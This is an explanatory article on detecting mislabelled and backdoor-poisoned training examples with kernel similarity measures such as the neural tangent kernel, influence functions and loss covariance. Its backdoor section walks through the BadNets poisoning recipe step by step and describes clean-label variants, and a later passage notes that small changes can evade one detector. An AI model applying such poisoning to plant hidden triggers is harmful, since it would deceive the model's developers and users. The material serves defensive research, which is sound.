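# Kernel-based detection of poisoned and mislabelled training examples

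## What are poisoned and mislabelled examples, and how could similarity expose them?

Kernel-based detection methods look for harmful examples in a machine-learning training set by measuring how similar the examples are to one another. Mislabelled examples have the wrong label, usually by accident. Poisoned examples come from an attacker who alters part of the training set to plant hidden behaviour in the model. A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a number for their similarity. One such function, the neural tangent kernel, is derived from the neural network itself and roughly measures how much learning one example changes the network's output on the other.

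Most of the research concerns image classification, a form of supervised learning. The developer starts with a training set of inputs, each paired with a label. A network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, turns an input into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the label. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the training set, and the developer then checks the accuracy on a separate test set. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as frog, truck or ship.

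This procedure does not check that the labels are right. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*), so a low training loss is not evidence that the data is clean.

### Wrong labels

Label errors come from careless annotators, ambiguous images and automatic labelling systems. They occur even in the data that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. An algorithm flagged possible errors for this study, and people then checked them.

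Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the easy way to arrange this is to corrupt clean labels on purpose. The simplest method is symmetric noise, which flips labels at random. With K classes and a noise rate ε, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, an image of a frog keeps its label 80% of the time and gets each wrong label, such as truck, about 2.2% of the time. Asymmetric noise instead flips labels in each class to one particular other class, imitating annotators who confuse similar classes such as trucks and automobiles. Pickler and colleagues use a sparse noise of this kind, called pairflip.

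Human labelling errors are less regular than synthetic ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. All three agreed on only 60.27% of the images. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority-vote labels 9.03% of the time. The researchers also built a deliberately hard version that uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, which makes 40.21% of its labels wrong. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and they mostly mistook animals for other animals. The errors also depended on the particular image and not just on its class, which neither of the synthetic recipes reproduces.

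### Backdoors and the BadNets recipe

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack for neural networks. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on clean data. They first attacked a network that classified handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, put a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. With the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. In a second experiment,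 on US traffic signs, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Later researchers applied Gu and colleagues' attack to CIFAR-10, which the original work did not use. They mostly assumed a weaker attacker, who can alter some of the training data but cannot control the training process.

1. The attacker chooses a target label, say "bird", and picks a small share of the training images at random.
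2. He stamps the same patch on each of them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, used a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner; other groups used a yellow or a red square.
3. He changes the label of every stamped image to "bird".
4. The victim trains a network on the whole set in the ordinary way.
5. To see whether the attack worked, the researcher tests the network twice, on clean test images and on the same images with the patch. A successful attack leaves the first accuracy about where it was and turns the second set of predictions into "bird".

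The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class, excluding images that already belong to that class, since assigning them to it is correct. Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.15%. Detection experiments often use far more. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, put a yellow square on 10%, or about 5,000 images.

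The number of poisoned examples may matter more to the attacker than their share of the training set. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that for a class of simple models, including linear classifiers with spare dimensions, the attack works once there are enough poisoned examples, however small a fraction of the training set they make up. A larger training set therefore doesn't by itself protect these models.

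Nearly every BadNets example is also mislabelled, because a truck with a yellow square on it is still a truck, even if its label says bird. A person who looked at it would notice. The exceptions are the one in ten or so that were already birds. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by leaving the labels correct and altering only the inputs. Stamping the patch on real birds is not enough. When Turner and colleagues tried this approach, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes, even with a quarter of the class stamped. They explain that the network can recognise the birds from their ordinary features, so learning the patch helps it little. They therefore made the images harder to classify, using small perturbations that would not change how a person labels them, and then added the patch. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half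 of the classes.

### Kernels and the Gram matrix

A kernel gives the similarity of two examples as an inner product of their feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes an example, and the inner product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features describe an image: how frog-like it is, how truck-like it is, and how strongly the attacker's patch shows. A clean frog might have the vector (2, 0, 0), a stamped frog (2, 0, 3) and a stamped truck (0, 2, 3). The kernel value for the two stamped images is 2×0 + 0×2 + 3×3 = 9. The table of all such values is the Gram matrix:

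| | Clean frog | Stamped frog | Stamped truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean frog** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Stamped frog** | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| **Stamped truck** | 0 | 9 | 13 |

The table is symmetric, and its diagonal holds each example's similarity to itself, which is the squared length of its vector. Long vectors produce large values regardless of their direction, so many researchers divide each value by the lengths of its two vectors to get the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical examples. Here it is 0.69 for the two stamped images and 0.55 for the two frogs.

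By either measure, the stamped frog is closer to a truck than to another frog, entirely because of the 3 in the last place. If that were 0.5, the kernel value for the two stamped images would fall from 9 to 0.25, the value for the two frogs would stay at 4, and the attack would be barely visible in the table. Whether a Gram matrix exposes a backdoor therefore depends on where the features come from, and the candidates differ considerably in how they compute features from a network. Size is also a practical concern, since the full matrix for the CIFAR-10 training set has 2.5 billion entries.

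### Isolated errors and mutual support

A randomly mislabelled example usually has few near neighbours with the same wrong label. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) assume that examples with similar features mostly belong to the same true class. If symmetric noise at 20% changes a frog's label to "ship", and its ten nearest neighbours are all frogs, about eight of them will still be labelled "frog" and on average only 0.2 will be labelled "ship". *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) presents *Relabeler*, a system that still compares examples with their near neighbours but also uses a classifier trained on the examples that look clean. The signal is probably weaker for human errors, because a truck that somebody mistook for an automobile probably has real automobiles among its neighbours,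 and perhaps other trucks with the same wrong label.

At a poison rate of 1%, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 500 backdoored examples, all with the same patch and the same label. A network trained on this set gets consistent evidence that the patch means "bird". Khaddaj and colleagues therefore treat the trigger as one more feature of the data, supported by the examples that contain it, and object to the common habit of treating poisoned images as outliers. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) say that learning from some of the poisoned examples helps a network with the rest of them but not with the clean data, and that learning from clean examples helps with other clean examples but not with the poisoned ones. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset supported this for two attacks that change labels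 and one clean-label attack.

A detector for random label errors looks for examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples, while a detector for backdoors looks for a suspiciously consistent group. The same poisoned image can look mislabelled or consistent, depending on which network is used to compare it with other images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, none of which contained the patch, and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set that included 100 BadNets images. The poisoned images tended to have a high loss, like other mislabelled images. In networks trained on data from their clean-label attack, the poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images and often much lower.

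### Audit, trace-back and input screening

Papers on poisoned data often speak of "detection" without saying what the defender has to work with, and the difficulty depends heavily on that.

In an audit, the defender searches a training set for bad examples without having an example of the attack. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, the defender receives only the mixed dataset, without the trigger, the target label or any portion certified as clean. Other audits assume a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean, like the 1,024 images above. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that auditing for backdoors is impossible in general without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained network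 towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" in the unaltered dataset. A tight group of similar examples may come from a backdoor or from an ordinary regularity in the data, and similarity alone does not show which.

Trace-back begins after an attack has succeeded. The defender has a triggered input, the wrong output it produced and the training set, and wants to find the training examples responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a complement to defences that attackers keep breaking. Its method repeatedly clusters the training data and removes the benign part, and the paper reports precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across the attacks tested. The defender has a large advantage over the auditor because the known bad input contains the trigger.

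Input screening checks new inputs instead of training examples. The defender has a trained model and must decide whether a new image carries a trigger. Engel and colleagues tested this by finding the five training images most similar to each test image and flagging the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned. They call this forensics, but the rule assumes that somebody already knows which training images are poisoned, and a defender who knew that could delete them and retrain. A high score on their test shows that a kernel places triggered inputs close to poisoned training images, but it does not by itself show that anyone could have found those training images.

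### How researchers score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are bad. Recall is the share of the bad examples that the detector flags. When Turner and colleagues looked through the 300 or so images with the highest loss in the experiment above, they found about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, which makes a precision of roughly 7% and a recall of 20%. Picking images at random would have given a precision of 0.2%, so the ranking carried real information, though the person checking still had to go through some 280 harmless pictures. (Precision falls as poison becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same.)

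Precision and recall both depend on how many examples the detector flags. Two common measures avoid that choice by evaluating the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one; random scores give 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall; random scores give roughly the fraction of examples that are bad. Pickler and colleagues instead let each detector flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal, and report the share of wrong labels it missed.

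## How is the similarity of two training examples computed from a network?

The neural tangent kernel's definition follows from a single training step. A step on one example also changes the network's output on others, because all the outputs depend on the same parameters.

### One step of training

If a network has a single output f(x), its gradient on x, written ∇f(x), has one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which f(x) changes as that parameter changes. These entries are the tangent features of x.

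1. A training step on x moves the parameters a small way against the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, that gradient is ∇f(x) multiplied by a number e, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. With a step size of η, the parameters change by −η e ∇f(x).
2. Any small change δ in the parameters alters the output on another example x′ by about ∇f(x′) · δ.
3. The step on x therefore alters the output on x′ by about −η e × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

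The inner product in square brackets is the empirical NTK, K(x, x′). For the usual losses, e is the prediction error, the prediction minus the label. The online note *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* derives the kernel this way. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022), a survey of the theory, extends the result to a whole training set, where the output on x′ changes at a rate equal to the sum of error times kernel value over all training examples. A training example can therefore affect x′ strongly because the network gets it badly wrong or because it is similar to x′, and the kernel measures only the similarity.

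*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) describes similarity slightly differently, as the effect on x′ of a parameter change made for x. A change just large enough to raise the output on x by 0.1 raises the output on x′ by 0.1 × K(x, x′)/K(x, x).

In a linear model the tangent features are the inputs themselves, so the similarity is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose each input has two features, the object (1 for a car, −1 for a frog) and the strength of the attacker's trigger. A clean car is (1, 0), a poisoned car (1, 3) and a poisoned frog (−1, 3). The kernel value is 8 for the two poisoned points and 1 for the two cars. Raising the output on the poisoned car by 0.1 raises it by 0.08 on the poisoned frog and by only 0.01 on the clean car. This measure isn't symmetric. Raising the output on the clean car by 0.1 also raises it by 0.1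 on the poisoned car, because the two cars have the same object feature and the clean car has no trigger. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also use two symmetric versions, the plain inner product and the cosine. The cosine is 0.8 for the two poisoned points and 0.32 for the two cars.

### Why detectors use the trained network

Theorists first studied this kernel in infinitely wide networks, where it stays the same throughout training. Golikov and colleagues explain why using a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. The output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √n, and each weight starts at a size of about 1. Because of the division, training changes each weight by only on the order of 1/√n, which is about a thousandth of its starting value with a million neurons. These small changes add up, so the output can still change a great deal. But the kernel is an average over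 the neurons, each of which barely changes. As n grows, the average settles at a value that depends on neither the random starting weights nor the training time.

Such a kernel depends on the architecture and the two inputs but not on the training data, so it cannot give a yellow square extra weight for predicting "bird" in the training set. A small patch covers few of an image's pixels, so the kernel would probably compare poisoned images mostly by their ordinary content.

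Real networks learn new features during training, and their kernels change. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked an approximate kernel on all of CIFAR-10 during training. In convolutional and wide residual networks, it kept changing until about epoch 150 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They also used kernel regression to predict each test image's label from its kernel values with the training images. Kernels from trained weights gave more accurate predictions than kernels from the random starting weights.

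Detectors therefore compute the empirical NTK after training, although this weakens its theoretical justification. A network trained by gradient descent corresponds exactly to a kernel method only if the kernel adds up contributions from every step of training. A kernel computed from the final parameters leaves out the earlier steps, so how well it describes the network has to be tested experimentally.

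### Networks with many outputs

A classifier with C classes has C outputs, each with its own gradient, g_c(x) for class c. For each pair of examples x and x′, the full empirical NTK contains a C-by-C block of numbers, with an entry g_c(x) · g_d(x′) for every pair of classes c and d. The CIFAR-10 training set has 250 billion such entries, which take more than 1.8 terabytes of memory according to Mohamadi and colleagues. Replacing each block with a single number reduces the memory to about 18 gigabytes.

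Engel and colleagues do so with the trace NTK, which adds up the entries on the diagonal of the block, where the two classes are the same:

trNTK(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x) · g_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

Here ‖g(x)‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the C gradients of x. The formula is equivalent to joining each example's gradients into one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

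The pseudo-NTK of Mohamadi and colleagues adds up the gradients before it multiplies them:

pNTK(x, x′) = (1/C) [Σ_c g_c(x)] · [Σ_c g_c(x′)]

This requires one gradient per example instead of C. Multiplying out the brackets shows that it includes all the entries in the block, while the trace NTK includes only the diagonal. In a wide network with random weights, the entries off the diagonal are close to zero. Mohamadi and colleagues proved, for fully connected networks at the start of training, that the relative error of their approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows. The proof doesn't cover trained networks. In their experiments, the difference between the full kernel and the approximation often grew during training, but within 50 epochs kernel regression gave almost identical predictions with either one, which Mohamadi and colleagues can't explain.

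Both formulas still use gradients with one entry per parameter, about 11 million for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Engel and colleagues shorten these gradients by random projection. They multiply every gradient by the same random matrix P, which has 10,240 rows, and replace g_c(x) with P g_c(x) in either formula. Each of the 10,240 entries in the projected gradient is a random mixture of all the original entries. The projection approximately preserves lengths and angles with high probability, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. When Engel and colleagues compared the projected trace NTK with the full one on ResNet18 and on a language model, large discrepancies were exponentially rare.

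### The last layer as part of the kernel

In most classifiers the score for class c is the inner product of a weight vector w_c with h(x), the activations in the layer before the output. The gradient of that score with respect to w_c is simply h(x). The numerator of the trace NTK therefore splits into two parts:

Σ_c g_c(x) · g_c(x′) = C × h(x) · h(x′) + contributions from the earlier layers

The inner product h(x) · h(x′) is last-layer similarity. It needs no gradients, only one run of the network per example.

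The earlier layers also contribute to the similarity. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in a network without shared weights, K(x, x′) is a weighted sum over all the activations in the network. Each term multiplies an activation on x by the same activation on x′, and its weight depends on how strongly the neurons that use the activation affect the output on both inputs. A neuron that responds to a patch contributes to the similarity of two stamped images only if it affects the output on both. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so the kernel compares weighted sums over positions and is partly insensitive to where a feature appeared.

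Engel and colleagues also tried a simpler method, the embedding kernel, which adds up the inner products of activations from several layers without weighting them by their effect on the output. They suspect that using only the last layer discards useful information. Late in training, the last-layer activations of examples in one class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. A stamped truck labelled "bird" could therefore be close to a clean bird in the last layer even if the network relies on quite different features of the two in earlier layers.

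### Loss gradients and prediction errors

Many methods compare loss gradients instead of tangent features. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers the same training step but estimates the change in the loss on x′ instead of the output. A step on x lowers that loss by about η × ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(x′), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the parameters, or raises it if the product is negative. The paper's method, TracIn, adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and weights each by the step size at the time. On handwritten digits, the approximation for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

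A loss gradient is the tangent features multiplied by the prediction error. With one output, ∇ℓ(x) = e ∇f(x), so loss-gradient similarity equals e × e′ × K(x, x′). With C classes, each class has its own error, which is the predicted probability minus 1 for the labelled class and the predicted probability for every other class. The loss gradient is then Σ_c e_c g_c(x). Garima and colleagues show that, in the final layer, loss-gradient similarity equals the inner product of the two error vectors times last-layer similarity, or (e · e′) × (h(x) · h(x′)).

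The label therefore affects the similarity through the error. If two examples have the same label, e · e′ is zero or more, because both errors are negative for the labelled class and positive for the rest. If their labels differ, the product can be negative, and it usually is when the errors fall mainly on those two labels. Tangent features and last-layer activations don't depend on the example's own label, although the training set's labels helped determine the trained parameters.

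The size of the error matters as well, and it can overturn a ranking. Return to the linear model and suppose that the attacker's target is "car", so that all three points have that label. Let the model convert its output into a probability of "car", as logistic regression does. If it has learned to rely on the trigger alone, with weights of 0 for the object and about 1.53 for the trigger, it gives both poisoned points a probability of 0.99 and the clean car only 0.5. The errors are then 0.01 for each poisoned point and 0.5 for the clean car, ignoring the minus signs, which cancel in the products. With the poisoned car as the query, the scores are:

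| Similarity to the poisoned car | Poisoned frog | Clean car |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK | 8 | 1 |
| Cosine of tangent features | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Loss-gradient product | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The raw loss-gradient product is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005 for the clean car and 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.0008 for the poisoned frog, so the car ranks first. The car shares little with the query but scores higher because the model has not yet learned it. This is a realistic concern in backdoor detection, since a network often learns a trigger thoroughly.

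Small errors also make the scores noisy. Garima and colleagues advise against using only the final model, because loss gradients are tiny once training has converged. Charpiat and colleagues add that, in a network trained on noisy labels, the loss gradients left at the end point in random directions because of label noise the network could not fit, so they prefer the gradient of the output.

### What cosine normalisation does

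With one output, the length of a loss gradient is the size of the error times the length of the tangent features. Dividing by the gradients' lengths therefore cancels both and leaves only the direction, which is why the last row of the table repeats the second. The sign of the error still affects the score. If the clean car's error had had the opposite sign, its score would have been −0.32. With several classes, the relative sizes of the errors across classes also affect the score. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a linear classifier the cosine of two loss gradients equals the cosine of the error vectors times the cosine of the inputs.

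Hanawa and colleagues also tested how much normalisation matters, using six datasets of images, text and tables. For each test example, they found the most similar training example and checked whether it belonged to the class that the model had predicted. On average, it did 99.6% of the time with the cosine of loss gradients and 70.1% with the raw product. The raw product repeatedly selected the same few training examples with very long gradients, whatever the test example. Because loss gradients depend on the label, this test is lenient for them, so they also ran a harder one. They randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained new models, and checked whether the most similar training example came from the same original class as the test example. The cosine of loss gradients succeeded 75.3% of the time, the cosine of last-layer activations 63.6% and the raw product 40.3%.

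Normalisation removes self-influence, a common signal for wrong labels, because every example has a cosine of 1 with itself. It also gives a near-zero gradient the same weight as a large one, which may amplify noise when the network fits nearly every training example.

### Influence functions and loss covariance

An influence function answers a different question: what would happen to the loss on x′ if x had slightly more weight in the training set and training ran to completion again? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method from statistics. Giving x a little extra weight shifts the best parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x), where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The loss on x′ then changes at the rate

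−∇ℓ(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Apart from the sign, this is loss-gradient similarity with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is flatter, because the other training examples constrain the parameters less there and x can move them further.

Koh and Liang illustrated the difference with a logistic model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. Including the inverse Hessian revealed that many of the 7s were harmful.

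The errors remain in the formula, however, so examples with a high loss still tend to dominate. In the linear example, a Hessian computed from the three points alone gives the trigger direction somewhat more weight. This narrows the clean car's lead over the poisoned frog from about six to one to four to one but doesn't reverse it. (The three-point model is not at a minimum of its loss, as the theory requires, so this only illustrates the weighting.)

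Neural networks violate the theory's assumptions more seriously. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian usually has no inverse because some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. The matrix also has one row and one column per parameter, so for a large network it is too big to invert directly, and practical methods approximate the inverse.

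Loss covariance avoids the Hessian. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, perturb the trained parameters at random many times, record the loss of every example each time, and calculate how far the losses of two examples rise and fall together:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here z is an example with its label, and w is a random set of parameters near the trained ones, w\*. The probability density of w is proportional to exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where L is the total training loss. The constant β keeps the loss low, and γ keeps w close to w\*. To sample w, the researchers start at w\* and take many small training steps with added noise. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, which serves the same purpose as cosine normalisation.

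When the perturbations are small, the loss of each example changes by about its loss gradient times the perturbation. The covariance is then approximately ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ S ∇ℓ(z′), where S is the covariance matrix of the perturbations. If the perturbations were equally large in all directions, this would be proportional to ordinary loss-gradient similarity. But the perturbations must keep the loss low, so they are larger in directions where the loss is flat, and S is roughly the inverse of the damped Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) establishes this connection formally. It defines the influence of one example on another as the negative of this covariance and shows that the leading term of this influence is the damped influence function.

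Larger perturbations change the losses in ways that a gradient at a single point doesn't capture. In the linear model, a perturbation that greatly reduced the trigger's weight would raise the losses of both poisoned points, even though their loss gradients are nearly zero. Loss covariance might therefore still detect similarity between examples that the network has learned well.

Adam and colleagues tested the measure on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered around zero, while covariances between two problems of the same type were much larger. For an ImageNet classifier, the correlations between 10,000 images followed the hierarchy of label categories, placing dogs near other mammals, for example. They found no coherent structure before training.

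The calculation needs no gradient for each example, but it requires running the network on every example for every draw. Kreer and colleagues conclude that it takes less compute than a leading approximation of influence functions when there are few queries and more when there are many. They concede that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, which partly define what the method measures.

### How faithful and how expensive the kernels are

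A kernel from a trained network is useful for detection only if it reflects how the network treats its inputs. Engel and colleagues test this by building a second classifier from the kernel. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of the new input's kernel values with all the training examples, plus a constant. They fit the weights on the original training data and use the Kendall rank correlation to compare the probabilities that the network and the kernel classifier assign to the correct class across the test set. This correlation is the number of pairs of test examples that the two models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

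For the trace NTK, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset, so the two models put between 85% and 94% of pairs in the same order. It was lower, at 0.64, for a network trained on poisoned data. The table gives the figures for two of the eight, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT-base on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. It also gives the computing time on a single A100 graphics processor where Engel and colleagues report it.

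| Kernel | Correlation, ResNet18 | Correlation, BERT-base | Time, ResNet18 | Time, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.78 | 0.81 | 389 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 0.66 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.12 hours | 22 minutes |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.41 | 0.72 | 7.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Embedding kernel | 0.77 | 0.65 | – | – |
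| Last-layer cosine | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | – |

The trace NTK did best on both networks, and normalisation improved it considerably. The projected pseudo-NTK may have done poorly on ResNet18 because it uses the sum of the ten scores, and adding the same amount to every score changes that sum without changing the predicted probabilities.

The correlations for two-class problems may look better than they are. In a thought experiment with two equally common classes, Engel and colleagues calculate that two unrelated models would have a correlation of about 0.5 if both were highly accurate. The ranking of the kernels also depends on the targets used to fit the second classifier. When Engel and colleagues used the network's own outputs instead of the true labels, the correlation on ResNet18 fell to 0.44 for the trace NTK, rose to 0.67 for the projected pseudo-NTK and stayed at 0.63 for last-layer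 similarity. That experiment used a single trained ResNet18, and it gives no clear reason to prefer one kernel over another for such a network.

Even with a faithful kernel, the most similar training examples may not explain a prediction. With the trace NTK, the second classifier's scores came from small contributions by very many training examples, and the largest few accounted for little of the total. Engel and colleagues think that showing only the top few could be misleading, although a detector that looks for poisoned neighbours may need only the right ranking.

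The kernels differ far more in computation time than in correlation. On ResNet18, projection made the trace NTK about 350 times faster to compute and lowered the correlation by only 0.04. Engel and colleagues now think that their code for the full version was inefficient, so the true speedup may be smaller. They recommend the projected trace NTK for networks with few outputs. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of classes, so for a classifier with very many classes, the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only version of the tangent kernel that is practical to compute.

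## How does similarity reveal a wrong label?

Suppose a network treats three images as very similar, but two are labelled "frog" and the third is labelled "ship". The ship label is probably wrong. Methods for finding wrong labels rely on some version of this reasoning, but measure the conflict differently and fail in different cases.

### Leave-one-out error

Kernel regression predicts a label for an input x as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i). The weights are α = K⁻¹y, where y lists the training labels as numbers and K is the Gram matrix with a constant, the ridge, added to its diagonal. A larger ridge makes the regression fit individual labels less closely.

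To test a label, one can leave its example out, fit the regression to the others and compare the prediction with the label. This doesn't require a new fit for every example, because the full matrix already gives the error:

e_i = (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii

In the example, let "frog" be +1 and "ship" be −1. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the others, and the ridge is 0.2, so K has 1.2 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has about 1.79 on the diagonal and −0.71 elsewhere. K⁻¹y is therefore about (1.79, 1.79, −3.21), and dividing by 1.79 gives errors of 1.0, 1.0 and −1.8. Calculating the errors directly, by leaving out one image at a time, gives the same values. When the third image is left out, the prediction for it is 0.8, which is 1.8 away from its label. When a frog is left out, the remaining two labels cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 1.0.

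The formula uses only similarities and labels, so an unusual but correctly labelled example can look as bad as a mislabelled one. A correctly labelled ship that the network treats as similar to two frogs, perhaps because of a green background, would also get an error of −1.8.

Wrong labels also distort the predictions for their neighbours. If the third label were "frog" too, all three errors would be only 0.2. This makes it hard to know which predictions to trust in a dataset with many wrong labels. Tang, Zhu and de Jong (2021), in *Detecting Label Noise via Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, address this by estimating a separate amount of noise for each label. They use Gaussian process regression, a probabilistic form of kernel regression that also gives each prediction a standard deviation. Instead of adding the same ridge to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix, they add a noise variance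 σ_i to the i-th entry. When σ_i is large, label i has little effect on the regression.

They choose the variances that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising log|K| + yᵀK⁻¹y. Adding noise to a label that conflicts with its neighbours lowers the second term, but any added noise raises the first, so the method doesn't simply declare every label noisy. The variances start at positive values, and each step multiplies them by a factor:

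σ_i ← σ_i × (K⁻¹y)_i² / (K⁻¹)_ii

This factor equals the squared leave-one-out error divided by the model's predicted variance for the left-out label. The noise estimate therefore grows when the squared error is larger than the predicted variance, and shrinks when it is smaller. If we replace the ridge in the example with three noise variances that all start at 0.2, the first update changes them to 0.36 for each frog and 1.16 for the ship. Further updates move the frogs' variances towards 0 and the ship's towards about 3.3. By then the ship has almost no effect on the regression, and the frogs' leave-one-out errors have fallen from 1.0 to about 0.28.

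Tang and colleagues developed the method for numerical labels, such as the energies of molecules. Their proof that the updates converge covers only the case in which different examples have no similarity to each other, but the updates converged in virtually all of their experiments. The method separated noisy labels from clean ones less well when the errors were smaller or affected more of the labels. Tang and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by making many small changes that stay within the model's predicted uncertainty.

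### Disagreement with similar examples

Nearest-neighbour methods skip the regression and compare a label directly with the labels of the most similar examples. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) states their assumption that an example and its k nearest neighbours have the same true label. This is harder to satisfy as k grows, so the paper requires it only for the two nearest neighbours. Zhu and colleagues rely on a looser version of the assumption and also assume that neighbours are equally prone to each kind of labelling error.

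Their simpler method takes a vote among the neighbours and flags a label that differs from the winner. Close votes are unreliable because a few chance errors can change the result. Their second method therefore ranks the examples in each class by a score, which is the labelled class's share of the vote divided by the length of the vector of all the shares. Suppose one image has votes of 60% and 40% for two classes and is labelled with the 40% class. Another has votes of 34%, 33% and 33% and is labelled with the 34% class. By vote share alone, the first label looks better, at 0.40 against 0.34. But it has the lower score, at 0.55 against 0.59, because most of the first image's votes go to a single other class. The method then estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and flags that many of the lowest-scoring examples.

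Zhu and colleagues prefer features from a network that has not been trained on the suspect labels. A network that has learned to call a mislabelled frog a ship may place it among the ships, where its label no longer looks odd. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a system for identifying radio transmitters by their signals, guards against this by learning features without labels. It then scores each example by the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same label. An empirical NTK computed after training on the suspect data lacks this protection.

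Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, compare every pair of examples instead of a fixed number of neighbours. They use a trained network's features h and its vector of predicted class probabilities p:

k(x, x′) = [max(0, cos(h, h′)) × (p · p′)]^t

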